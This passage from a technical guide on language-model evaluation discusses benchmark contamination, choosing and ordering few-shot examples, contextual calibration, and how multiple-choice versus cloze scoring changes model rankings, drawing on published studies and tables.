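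The adjustment assumes that if an exam is harder for people, it is harder for models by the same amount. The same comparison showed a much smaller discrepancy on HMMT, a less prominent university-run tournament, which supports contamination as the explanation. Because the inflation differs so much between models, it can change their ranking as well as raise their scores.

Contamination also affects coding tests. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from its identification number alone.

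This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. OpenAI's audit of the tests gives a rough idea of how much they could have gained. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. For example, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that had memorized the original fix could supply the name, which other models would have to guess.

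OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, but other testers continued. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97%, meaning it failed 15 of the 500 tasks. If the 82 flawed tasks were still in the set unchanged, it passed at least 67 of them. It may have passed many of those from memory or by correctly guessing what the hidden tests require. The next two models scored 96.4% and 96.2%, so the top three were within four tasks of one another. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

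### New and private questions

One way to avoid contamination is to use questions that didn't exist when developers trained the model. MathArena tests models on mathematics contest problems within hours or days of each contest. Its 2025 results cover more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. The runs cost about $2,000, and the questions were free because the contest organisers write them.

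New questions can still resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these problems were easy, and the overlap didn't change the overall results.

Two other limits are harder to avoid:

- *Contests are small.* An AIME year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Even averaged over four contests with four attempts per problem, GPT-5's 91.3% had a margin of 2.4 points either way, and the next two models were within one point of it.
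- *Questions are new only once.* GPT-5, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast led the table, but their makers released all three after the contests. MathArena marks such results, because those models could have trained on the problems.

Another remedy is to keep the questions secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. Two are public, and models are scored on the other 48. Because those 48 aren't online, Epoch AI can let models search the web during the test.

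Secrecy makes results harder to check, because outsiders can't rerun the test or look for faulty questions. Balunovic and colleagues add that the owner of a private test can give some companies access and refuse others. Private tests are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. OpenAI has experts privately write the tasks for its test GDPval and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

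A new benchmark may not stay useful for long. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that models max out most benchmarks within months and very good ones within a year or two. This makes it difficult to compare models from different years. An evaluator comparing a 2026 model with one from 2023 can run the older model on new questions if it is still available. Otherwise, the only shared scores come from old public tests, whose answers have had three more years to get into the newer model's training data.

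## Choosing the worked examples in the prompt

After choosing the questions, an evaluator has to decide whether to put worked examples before them in the prompt. A few-shot prompt also requires decisions about how many examples to use, where to take them from, and how to arrange them, each of which can change the score.

### What worked examples do

A worked example can raise a score in three ways. It shows the form an answer should take, such as a single letter. It shows which labels are possible, such as "strongly positive" as well as "positive" for a review. It may also teach the task by showing a method the model would not otherwise have used. In a mathematics test, a gain from format means only that the harness had been marking correct solutions wrong.

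One way to separate the effects of showing the answer format and teaching the task is to take the examples from another subject. Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, before arithmetic questions. The examples helped considerably on AQUA-RAT, an arithmetic test that also has lettered options, but much less on MultiArith, where the answer is a number. The examples contained no arithmetic, which suggests that the difference came from the answer format.

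Another way is to blank out parts of the examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this on GSM8K with recent open-weight models. They replaced the example questions with "xxx", then the working as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step, but it stayed above the zero-shot level until the closing phrase was also replaced.

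The reason was that the prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, but the harness scored the last number in the text. The examples led the models to end with the answer, so the harness found it. Cheng and colleagues then changed the harness to read the boxed number for both kinds of prompt. With this change, most of the stronger models had the same or lower accuracy with eight examples as they did with none. A few older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained clearly. Since the format no longer affected the score, these models had probably learned something about solving the problems from the examples.

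To test whether examples help by revealing the labels, an evaluator can list the labels in the zero-shot instruction. Any remaining gain from few-shot examples must have another source.

### Number and source

Evaluators have used very different numbers of examples. According to Gu and colleagues, Hugging Face's leaderboard used 25 for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande, while another test suite, HELM, used none for HellaSwag. Gu and colleagues also collected published ARC-Challenge scores. Four models were scored by the same method on the leaderboard, with 25 examples, and in Meta's Llama 2 paper, with none. Their 25-example scores are 5 to 10 points higher. Llama 2 13B, for example, scored 59.4% on the leaderboard and 49.4% in the paper. Other details of the prompts may have contributed to the gap.

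More examples don't always help. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) had models sort about 550 Amazon reviews into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

| Worked examples | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 79.7% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| 30 | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| 40 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
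| 50 | 82.6% | 81.7% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, led GPT-4o by 12 points with 5 or 30 examples, and the two tied with 40. Huang and Wang drew only one set of examples for each number, so part of the variation in the gap may come from which reviews they drew. They also report each model's best result across the seven settings, which favours the model with the luckiest draw.

Examples should come from the training split or from questions set aside for the purpose. If a test question also appears among the examples, the prompt contains its answer. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) introduces a test of software architecture knowledge that had no training split. It sets aside 40 of the 2,154 questions as examples, five for each of eight categories, and scores every model on the remaining 2,114 in both the zero-shot and few-shot settings, so that both cover the same questions.

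The evaluator can use the same examples for every test question or draw new ones each time. A fixed set is easy to publish and gives every model identical prompts, but an unlucky choice affects the whole test. Drawing new examples for each question makes the overall result depend less on any one set. Others can repeat the test only if the evaluator publishes the draws, and every model should get the same draw for each question. A compromise is to run the test with several fixed sets and average the results.

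In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy depends on the set of examples in the prompt. They tested 15 models, mostly small open-weight ones, with ten sets of examples per task. Accuracy varied across sets with an average standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a two-point lead measured with one set could disappear with another.

### Balance over labels

Early work on GPT-3 showed why the mix of labels matters. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used SST-2, a set of film-review snippets that are either positive or negative, and found two kinds of pull on the model's answers:

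- *Frequent labels.* If most of the examples were positive, a 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 called most test snippets positive.
- *Recent labels.* The model also favoured labels near the end of the prompt. When three of four examples were positive but the last was negative, it called nearly 90% of the snippets negative.

The bias towards frequent labels explains why one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the topic it had just seen. The bias also affects tasks without a fixed list of answers. On the factual test LAMA, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, though only a quarter of the correct answers did.

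Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The evaluator keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the test question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows comes from the prompt or from the model's own habits. For each label i, the evaluator divides the probability on the real question, p(i), by the probability on the empty input, c(i):

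q(i) = p(i) / c(i)

The label with the largest q(i) becomes the answer. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the model assigned the input "N/A" probabilities of 61.8% for "positive" and 38.2% for "negative". Suppose it assigns a real review 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". The uncorrected answer is "positive", but dividing by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the answer becomes "negative".

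The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made it less dependent on the choice of examples. But Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that accuracy after calibration still varied widely when the same examples were reordered. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many closed services don't provide. An evaluator who calibrates one model should calibrate every model in the comparison.

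Balancing the examples is simpler and works with any model. In a multiple-choice test, it means spreading the examples' correct answers over the letters. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had the correct answer at A for all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning had scored at least 99.6% on a sample of them. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and how they read the model's answers, it scored 10% at most. For the corrected test, they balanced the examples over A, B, C and D so that the prompt would not bias models towards one letter.

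### Reasoning in the examples

Examples can give only the answers or also show the reasoning. This choice is largely separate from whether to use examples at all. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) measured the gain from chain of thought on many datasets and found it similar with and without examples. One exception was a task about allocating people to teams, where reasoning helped only with examples. In that task, the last step was complicated to describe in an instruction and clearer in a worked example.

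It matters more that the examples show the kind of response the instructions require. Manik and Wang compared two output rules on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, averaging the results over four open-weight models. One rule allowed only the answer, even though the prompt was nominally chain-of-thought. The other allowed up to four short reasoning steps before a final answer line.

| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer line |
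|---|---|---|
| No examples | 57.9% | 89.3% |
| With examples | 63.8% | 82.3% |

Adding examples raised accuracy by 6 points under the answer-only rule but lowered it by 7 when the models could reason, so an evaluator who tested only one rule would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. Format explains part of the difference. Examples cut the share of responses with no readable answer from 3.3% to 0.6% under the answer-only rule, but raised it from 7.4% to 9.9% when reasoning was allowed.

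### Order

Lu and colleagues tested all 24 possible orders of four SST-2 examples, two positive and two negative, on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing. Zhao and colleagues found a similarly wide range, from 54.3% to 93.4%, for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Larger models were steadier on easy tasks. The largest GPT-3's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on SST-2, but 7.3 points on classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

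An order that works well for one model may work badly for another, which is a more serious problem for comparisons between models. With one order, GPT-2 XL scored 88.7% and the next smaller GPT-2 scored 51.6%. Lu and colleagues also ranked the orders by accuracy for each model, and the rankings for the largest GPT-3 and the 2.7-billion-weight version were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Even giving both models the same order may therefore favour one of them by luck.

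Newer models usually vary less. Li and colleagues ran each of their ten example sets in ten orders. When only the order changed, accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, nearly as much as when the examples themselves changed. On MMLU it was 1.7 points. The one closed model they tested, GPT-5 Nano, was slightly more sensitive to the order (2.3 points) than to the choice of examples (2.0).

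In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports a much larger effect. Verma gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples and changed only the order of the examples.

| Order of the five examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (as in the source) | 35.8% |
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 | 48.0% |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 51.0% |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 68.9% |
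| 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 69.8% |

Verma's five scores span 34 points and have a standard deviation of 14.5 points, more than eight times what Li and colleagues found on MMLU. With 1,000 questions, chance moves a score by about 1.5 points, so the differences are real for this model and these prompts. But Verma tested only one model and five of the 120 possible orders of the examples, and warns against treating the result as typical.

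The order of the examples is more likely to have affected the format of Qwen3-8B's answers than its knowledge, though Verma did not count unreadable answers. If unreadable answers were equally common on easy and hard questions, about half of the answers in the worst run would have to be unreadable to lower the score from 69.8% to 35.8%. Another experiment in Verma's book shows that format problems can lower a score this much. Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on MMLU under three suitable set-ups, but 21.1% when the harness looked for the answer letter in the wrong place.

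A bias towards the most recent label could also have lowered the scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two of the orders end with the same example and scored 51.0% and 69.8%. Example 5 may also be a cause, since the table shows lower scores the nearer it was to the end of the prompt. With so few orders, this pattern could easily be chance, and running the test without example 5 would show whether it is.

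Three measurements would mostly show whether the order of the examples affected more than the format of the responses: the share of responses with no readable letter, the number of times the model chose each letter, and the accuracy among readable responses. If accuracy among readable responses stays near 70% in every order, the order affected only the format.

### One text or chat turns

For a chat model, the evaluator can put the examples and the test question into one message or lay them out as a conversation. In a conversation, each example question is a user message, each example answer is a model reply, and the test question is the final message.

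The conversation layout resembles the data chat models were trained on, and it presents the example answers as the model's own earlier replies, which may lead the model to copy their form more closely. Plain text also works with base models, so it is the natural choice when a comparison includes one. The two layouts are different prompts, so an evaluator should state which one produced a score. A trial on a few dozen questions will show whether every model gives readable answers in the chosen layout.

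### The OLMES rule

OLMES, the open standard from Gu and colleagues, specifies most of these choices. For each of its ten tasks, they picked five fixed examples by hand from the training split. They checked the examples for quality and balanced them across the labels, so that a prompt would not contain, say, four answers of A and one of B.

Researchers give several reasons for using five fixed, hand-picked examples with balanced labels. Fixing the examples makes results reproducible, as MMLU's standard five had already shown. Picking them by hand keeps out faulty questions, and balancing the labels avoids biasing the model towards one of them. Five examples also take little compute, and earlier studies had found little benefit from using more.

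The rule suits its purpose of comparing base models on multiple-choice questions. It prevents an evaluator from picking examples that favour one model, but the fixed set or its order may still happen to suit one model better. Huang and Wang's results also show that five examples may be too few for a task with less obvious labels.

### Whether few-shot prompting still helps

Base models need examples to show them what kind of text should follow the question. The evidence is mixed on whether models that can follow instructions also need them.

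*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead of giving examples. The paper gives no figures with this advice, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Huang and Wang's results contradict the word "consistently", since the same model gained 4 points from 5 examples and almost 15 from 30. Their instruction already listed the five labels and gave the output format, so the examples must have added something else. They may have shown where the raters drew the line between "positive" and "strongly positive", a convention that a model can't work out by reasoning. Mathematics problems have no such conventions except for the form of the answer.

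Cheng and colleagues found no consistent benefit from worked examples on GSM8K and MATH for models such as Qwen2.5 72B, even when they chose the examples by elaborate methods. Solutions written by stronger models made better examples but rarely beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models made little use of the examples. Cheng and colleagues think that newer models have already been trained on so much worked reasoning that a few more solutions add nothing.

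A model's total number of errors can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 questions wrong both times.

Santilli and colleagues tested 11 more recent models on SAKE with no examples and with five.

| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.15% | 93.71% | +1.56 |
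| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.57% | 94.23% | +0.66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.05% | 92.57% | +0.52 |
| GPT 5.4 | 93.95% | 94.13% | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.71% | 93.80% | +0.09 |
| Grok 4.2 | 93.28% | 93.14% | −0.14 |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 93.38% | 93.00% | −0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.66% | 93.14% | −0.52 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 92.48% | 91.06% | −1.42 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 90.96% | 89.31% | −1.65 |
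| DeepSeek v3.2 | 93.61% | 89.40% | −4.21 |

Five models improved and six got worse, most by less than a point. The ranking changed more than the averages did. DeepSeek v3.2 fell from fourth place to tenth, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from ninth to fourth.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that weaker models handle longer prompts poorly. The results by category make that doubtful for DeepSeek v3.2. Its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 78.3% on structural design patterns but rose slightly on creational patterns, although both categories had five examples. The choice of examples or the format of the answers may matter. The models could write only 10 to 16 tokens, and the harness assigned a random letter to any answer it couldn't read, so a model that began with an explanation would have lost points. Because of this limit, SAKE also does not measure how well models perform if they reason in writing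 before they answer.

Manik and Wang did let models write longer answers on mathematics problems. They tested seven open-weight models on four benchmarks and combined the results into a weighted score, in which GSM8K and MATH problems count for 70%. The two best models changed places:

| Weighted score | Zero-shot | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
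| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 77.6% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 75.1% | 74.2% | 75.8% |

The larger model led by 2.5 points zero-shot, which could be due to chance, and trailed by 5.9 points when the prompt had examples that included reasoning. The examples account for only part of that reversal, because asking for reasoning without examples had already put the smaller model ahead by 1.8 points.

For the larger model, the effect also depended on the task. Going from the zero-shot prompt to reasoned examples lowered its GSM8K score from 79.4% to 68.1% and raised its TruthfulQA score from 61.8% to 68.1%.

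On this evidence, zero-shot prompting is a reasonable default for instruction-tuned and reasoning models on mathematics and factual multiple-choice questions, as long as the instruction states the answer format and the harness can parse it. Examples are still worth trying when the labels follow a convention that is hard to describe.

### Comparing a five-shot score with a zero-shot score

If one model has only a published five-shot score and another has only a zero-shot score, subtracting the usual benefit of five examples from the five-shot score can give a wrong estimate. SAKE provides an example, because we can check the estimate against its full results.

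Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92.15% zero-shot, about 1.5 points below DeepSeek v3.2's 93.61%. If only Haiku's five-shot score of 93.71% were known, the two models would look about equal. Correcting for the average effect of five examples, a drop of 0.48 points across the 11 models, would make the comparison less accurate. It would put Haiku's zero-shot score at 94.19%, about 0.6 points above DeepSeek's.

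The average fails because the effect of examples depends on the model, task and prompt. On MMLU, examples helped GPT-3, while Verma found that Qwen3-14B scored 2 points lower with five examples than with none. The effect also changes during one model's training. In *No Second Run*, SII and Xinxu AI (2026) tested successive versions of a base model on the coding test HumanEval under several protocols, and the highest-scoring protocol changed as training went on.

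The remedy is to run at least one of the models both ways:

1. Choose a model that is still available and repeat its published test. If the new score differs from the published one by more than chance allows, some part of the set-up is different, and the evaluator should find it before going on.
2. Run the same model under the other model's protocol. Copy the questions, wording, examples, order, length limit and answer reading, as well as the number of shots.
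3. Count the unreadable answers in both runs. A large difference between the counts means that the examples mainly changed the format.
4. Compare the two models' scores under the protocol they now share.

If both models are available, the evaluator should run each one zero-shot and with five examples, because the ranking can depend on the prompt. Rerunning only Haiku would show DeepSeek ahead by 1.5 points zero-shot, while rerunning only DeepSeek would show Haiku ahead by 4.3 points with five examples. Both results are correct, and readers need to see both.

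If neither model is available, results from similar models on the same test can give a rough range for the effect of examples. On SAKE, that range runs from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 1.6. If the gap between a five-shot and a zero-shot score falls within that range, it is no evidence that either model is better. A gap outside the range is only suggestive, because the effect on either model may also fall outside it.

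## Scoring multiple-choice answers

After choosing the questions and worked examples, an evaluator needs a rule for marking a model's response right or wrong. Multiple-choice tests allow several rules, and switching between them can change a score more than most of the prompt choices described so far do.

### Four ways to read an answer

Gu and colleagues give an example from ARC-Easy, a school science test, that asks for the main material in Earth's core. The options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz, and the correct answer is B. A harness can determine the model's choice in four ways:

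- *Most probable letter.* The prompt shows the options. The harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and ignores all other tokens.
- *Written letter.* The prompt shows the options. The model writes a reply, and the harness checks it for the correct letter.
- *Full answer text.* The prompt shows the options. The harness computes the probability of each complete answer, such as "B. iron", and picks the highest.
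- *Cloze formulation.* The prompt shows only the question. The harness computes how probable each answer text, such as "iron", is as a continuation, and picks the highest.

When the prompt shows lettered options and the model must give a letter, researchers speak of the multiple-choice formulation.

The four methods can give different results on the same question. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to the word "The", 0.20 to B, 0.15 to C, 0.05 to A and 0.02 to D.

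| Method | Calculation | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | B 0.20, C 0.15, A 0.05, D 0.02 | B | Right |
| Written letter, first token only | "The" 0.45 | None | Wrong |
| Full answer text | "B. iron": 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120; "C. magma": 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 | C | Wrong |
| Cloze formulation | "iron" 0.10, "magma" 0.03, the others lower | Iron | Right |

In the full-text row, 0.60 and 0.90 are the probabilities of the remaining words given the letter. In the written-letter row, the model might have gone on to write "The answer is B". A harness that lets the model finish would then mark the answer correct, but it needs a rule for extracting the letter.

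### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three programs: the original MMLU code, which Meta had adapted; Stanford's HELM; and the program the leaderboard used, the January 2023 version of the Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI.

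All three programs used the same five worked examples, though possibly in different orders. The rest of the prompt differed slightly, and the scoring differed a lot.

| | Original code | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Question:" before the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | No | No | Yes |
| Scoring method | Most probable letter | Written letter | Full answer text, with its letter |

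The scores were as follows.

| MMLU accuracy | Original code | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

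LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code and 6.6 points higher with HELM, but 3.9 points lower with the Evaluation Harness. Falcon-7B ranked last with the original code and fifth with the Harness.

The Harness also narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores from 38 points to 19. It lowered the scores of the three largest LLaMA models by 9 to 15 points and raised those of the three weakest models by 7 to 10.

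Hugging Face did not test the prompt and the scoring method separately, but the scoring method is the more likely cause. The original code and HELM also had different prompts, yet their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the subject line hardly affected the ranking of models.

Full-text scoring could plausibly help weak models and hurt strong ones. A weak model that has not learned to answer with a letter may still assign higher probability to the right words than to the wrong ones. A strong model's choice of letter already gives its answer, and multiplying by the probabilities of the many words that follow can change that answer, as in the example about Earth's core.

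EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote the Harness's MMLU test to follow the original code and match its scores, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. An MMLU score from the Harness is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. A team that trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the old version would have gotten a score 15 points below the published one, and might have looked for a mistake in its training.

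### Correcting cloze scores for length and familiarity

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" used the cloze formulation because continuing a text suits a base model better than picking a letter from a list. This formulation also requires deciding whether and how to adjust for answer length, since each additional token can only lower an answer's probability, which gives short answers an advantage.

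Let q be the prompt with the question, a an answer text, and P(a | q) the probability that a follows q. Let T(a) be the number of tokens in the answer and C(a) the number of characters. Let u be a prompt with no question, just the word "Answer:". Gu and colleagues compare four scores:

- *Raw:* ln P(a | q)
- *Per token:* ln P(a | q) / T(a)
- *Per character:* ln P(a | q) / C(a)
- *Relative to the prior:* ln [P(a | q) / P(a | u)]

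The relative score measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. It works like contextual calibration, which divides a label's probability by its probability given an empty input.

An invented question asks why the Moon shines at night, and the correct answer is "reflected sunlight". Suppose that the model gives the answers these probabilities:

| Answer | Tokens | Characters, with leading space | P(a \| q) | P(a \| u) |
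|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 1 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| its own light | 3 | 14 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| reflected sunlight | 2 | 19 | 0.005 | 0.000001 |

The harness picks the answer with the highest score, which is the one closest to zero when the scores are negative.

| Answer | Raw | Per token | Per character | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | **−3.91** | −3.91 | −0.78 | 3.91 |
| its own light | −5.52 | **−1.84** | −0.39 | 5.30 |
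| reflected sunlight | −5.30 | −2.65 | **−0.28** | **8.52** |

"Fire" has the highest raw score because it is short. Dividing by the number of tokens puts "its own light" first, and only the other two corrections rank the right answer first. With different numbers, another correction could work best.

No correction worked best on every real test either. Gu and colleagues tried all four scores on 15 base models and ten benchmarks. These are the average accuracies on five of the benchmarks:

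| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | Per character | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| MMLU | 39.5% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

The relative score gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, but lowered their accuracy by more than 13 points on average on PIQA. Gu and colleagues explain that some tests have answers with unusual wording, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of "Bathtub". A model gives such phrases a low probability whatever the question, and the relative score compensates for that. The relative score needs extra computation, because the model must process every answer again without the question.

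The OLMES standard specifies one scoring method for each benchmark. It uses the relative score for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA; the per-character score for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and Social IQa; and the raw score for BoolQ and WinoGrande.

For BoolQ, Gu and colleagues decided against dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters, although doing so gave some models higher scores. The answers are "yes" and "no", each a single token, and the division favours "yes" merely because it has one more letter. This raised Pythia-1B's score from 56.6% to 61.1%, but the gain has nothing to do with how well the model understood the questions.

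To correct scores for answer length, EleutherAI prefers counting characters to counting tokens, because models divide text into tokens differently. Gu and colleagues find this argument weak, since the harness only compares answers within one model. They still chose characters, partly because common software already supported that method. The two methods gave similar averages on most tests.

They can still differ a lot for one model, as CommonsenseQA illustrates:

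| Scoring on CommonsenseQA | OLMo-7B-0424 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze, raw | 71.6% | 72.0% | +0.4 |
| Cloze, per token | 59.0% | 73.5% | +14.5 |
| Cloze, per character | 63.5% | 74.2% | +10.7 |
| Cloze, relative | 70.4% | 69.9% | −0.5 |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 85.8% | 73.9% | −11.9 |

Someone who wanted to promote either model could find a scoring rule that put it more than ten points ahead. Fixing the rule for each benchmark in advance, as OLMES does, prevents this. Gu and colleagues consulted results on the same benchmarks when choosing the rules, but they applied each rule to all the models. On average over the 15 models, the score under the chosen rule was at most 1.1 points below each model's best score.

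### Weak and strong models need different formats

Gu and colleagues also ran all 15 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, in both formulations, with five worked examples each time. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options and guessing gives about 25%, eight of the models were near chance with lettered options but clearly above it in the cloze formulation.

| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice formulation | Cloze formulation |
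|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| MPT-7B | 27.9% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7% | 69.0% |

Differences between weak models are clearer in the cloze formulation, while differences between strong models are clearer with lettered options. Pythia-1B and Falcon-7B, two weak models, are 18 points apart in the cloze formulation but only 3 points apart with letters. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, which are stronger, are less than a point apart in the cloze formulation but 12 points apart with letters.

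Llama 3 70B got 6.3% of the questions wrong when it answered by letter and 31% wrong in the cloze formulation. Part of the reason is that the cloze prompt leaves out the options, so a model can't compare them. It also can't sensibly score an answer such as "none of the above" without the other options in the prompt.

Size alone does not determine which format suits a model. On ARC-Challenge, StableLM2-1.6B scored 50.6% using answer letters, while the much larger Falcon-7B scored at chance.

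A model can learn to answer with letters during training. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's scores on MMLU's validation questions during training. The cloze score rose early, while the multiple-choice score stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens. The multiple-choice score then climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off. On the test questions, the finished model scored 54.4% with letters and 42.4% in the cloze formulation.

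Developers who watched only the multiple-choice score would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about MMLU's subjects in the first 400 billion tokens. They might then have mistaken the later rise for a sudden gain in knowledge, when the model was probably learning to use the answer letters.

On some tests, the cloze formulation still gives higher scores for some strong models. HellaSwag and WinoGrande involve choosing the text that continues a passage most naturally, which is close to what a base model learns in training. Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher on HellaSwag without answer letters (89.5% against 89.1%), and 4.5 points higher on WinoGrande. But in an extended set of 40 models, the strongest, Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher with letters on all ten benchmarks.

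### Taking the better of two results

OLMES runs every model in both the multiple-choice and cloze formulations on every benchmark and keeps the higher score. Weak and strong base models can then appear in one table, and nobody has to decide in advance which models can answer by letter. The rule also gives some protection against a model that tends to pick one letter, such as B, whatever the question. Such a model will usually score higher in the cloze formulation, which scores each answer separately and so isn't affected by the order of the options.

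| Average over ten benchmarks | Multiple-choice formulation | Cloze formulation | Better result on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 33.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.8% | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 68.9% | 68.0% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.9% | 77.8% | 88.4% |

Without the rule, an evaluator would have to choose between a format in which Falcon-7B scores barely above chance and one that lowers Llama 3 70B's score by 10 points.

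Keeping the higher of two scores inflates the result, just as picking the best of several prompts does. The effect is small, about 0.8 points at most if chance moves each score by about 1.5 points. It is largest for models in the middle, whose two scores are close together.

More seriously, the rule can compare two models in different formats. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES takes the cloze score of 54.2% for Llama 2 7B and the multiple-choice score of 67.3% for Llama 2 13B, a gap of 13.1 points. When both models are scored with the cloze formulation, the gap is 2.0 points. Most of the larger model's lead therefore comes from how well it uses lettered options, which may matter little to someone who plans to train the model further.

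The rule works well for a broad table of base models if the table marks which format produced each score, as OLMES does. A close comparison between two models should include each model's score in both formats. When every model in a comparison can answer with letters, as current instruction-tuned models can, using only the multiple-choice formulation is simpler and gives them all the same task.

### Letter scoring behind a chat template

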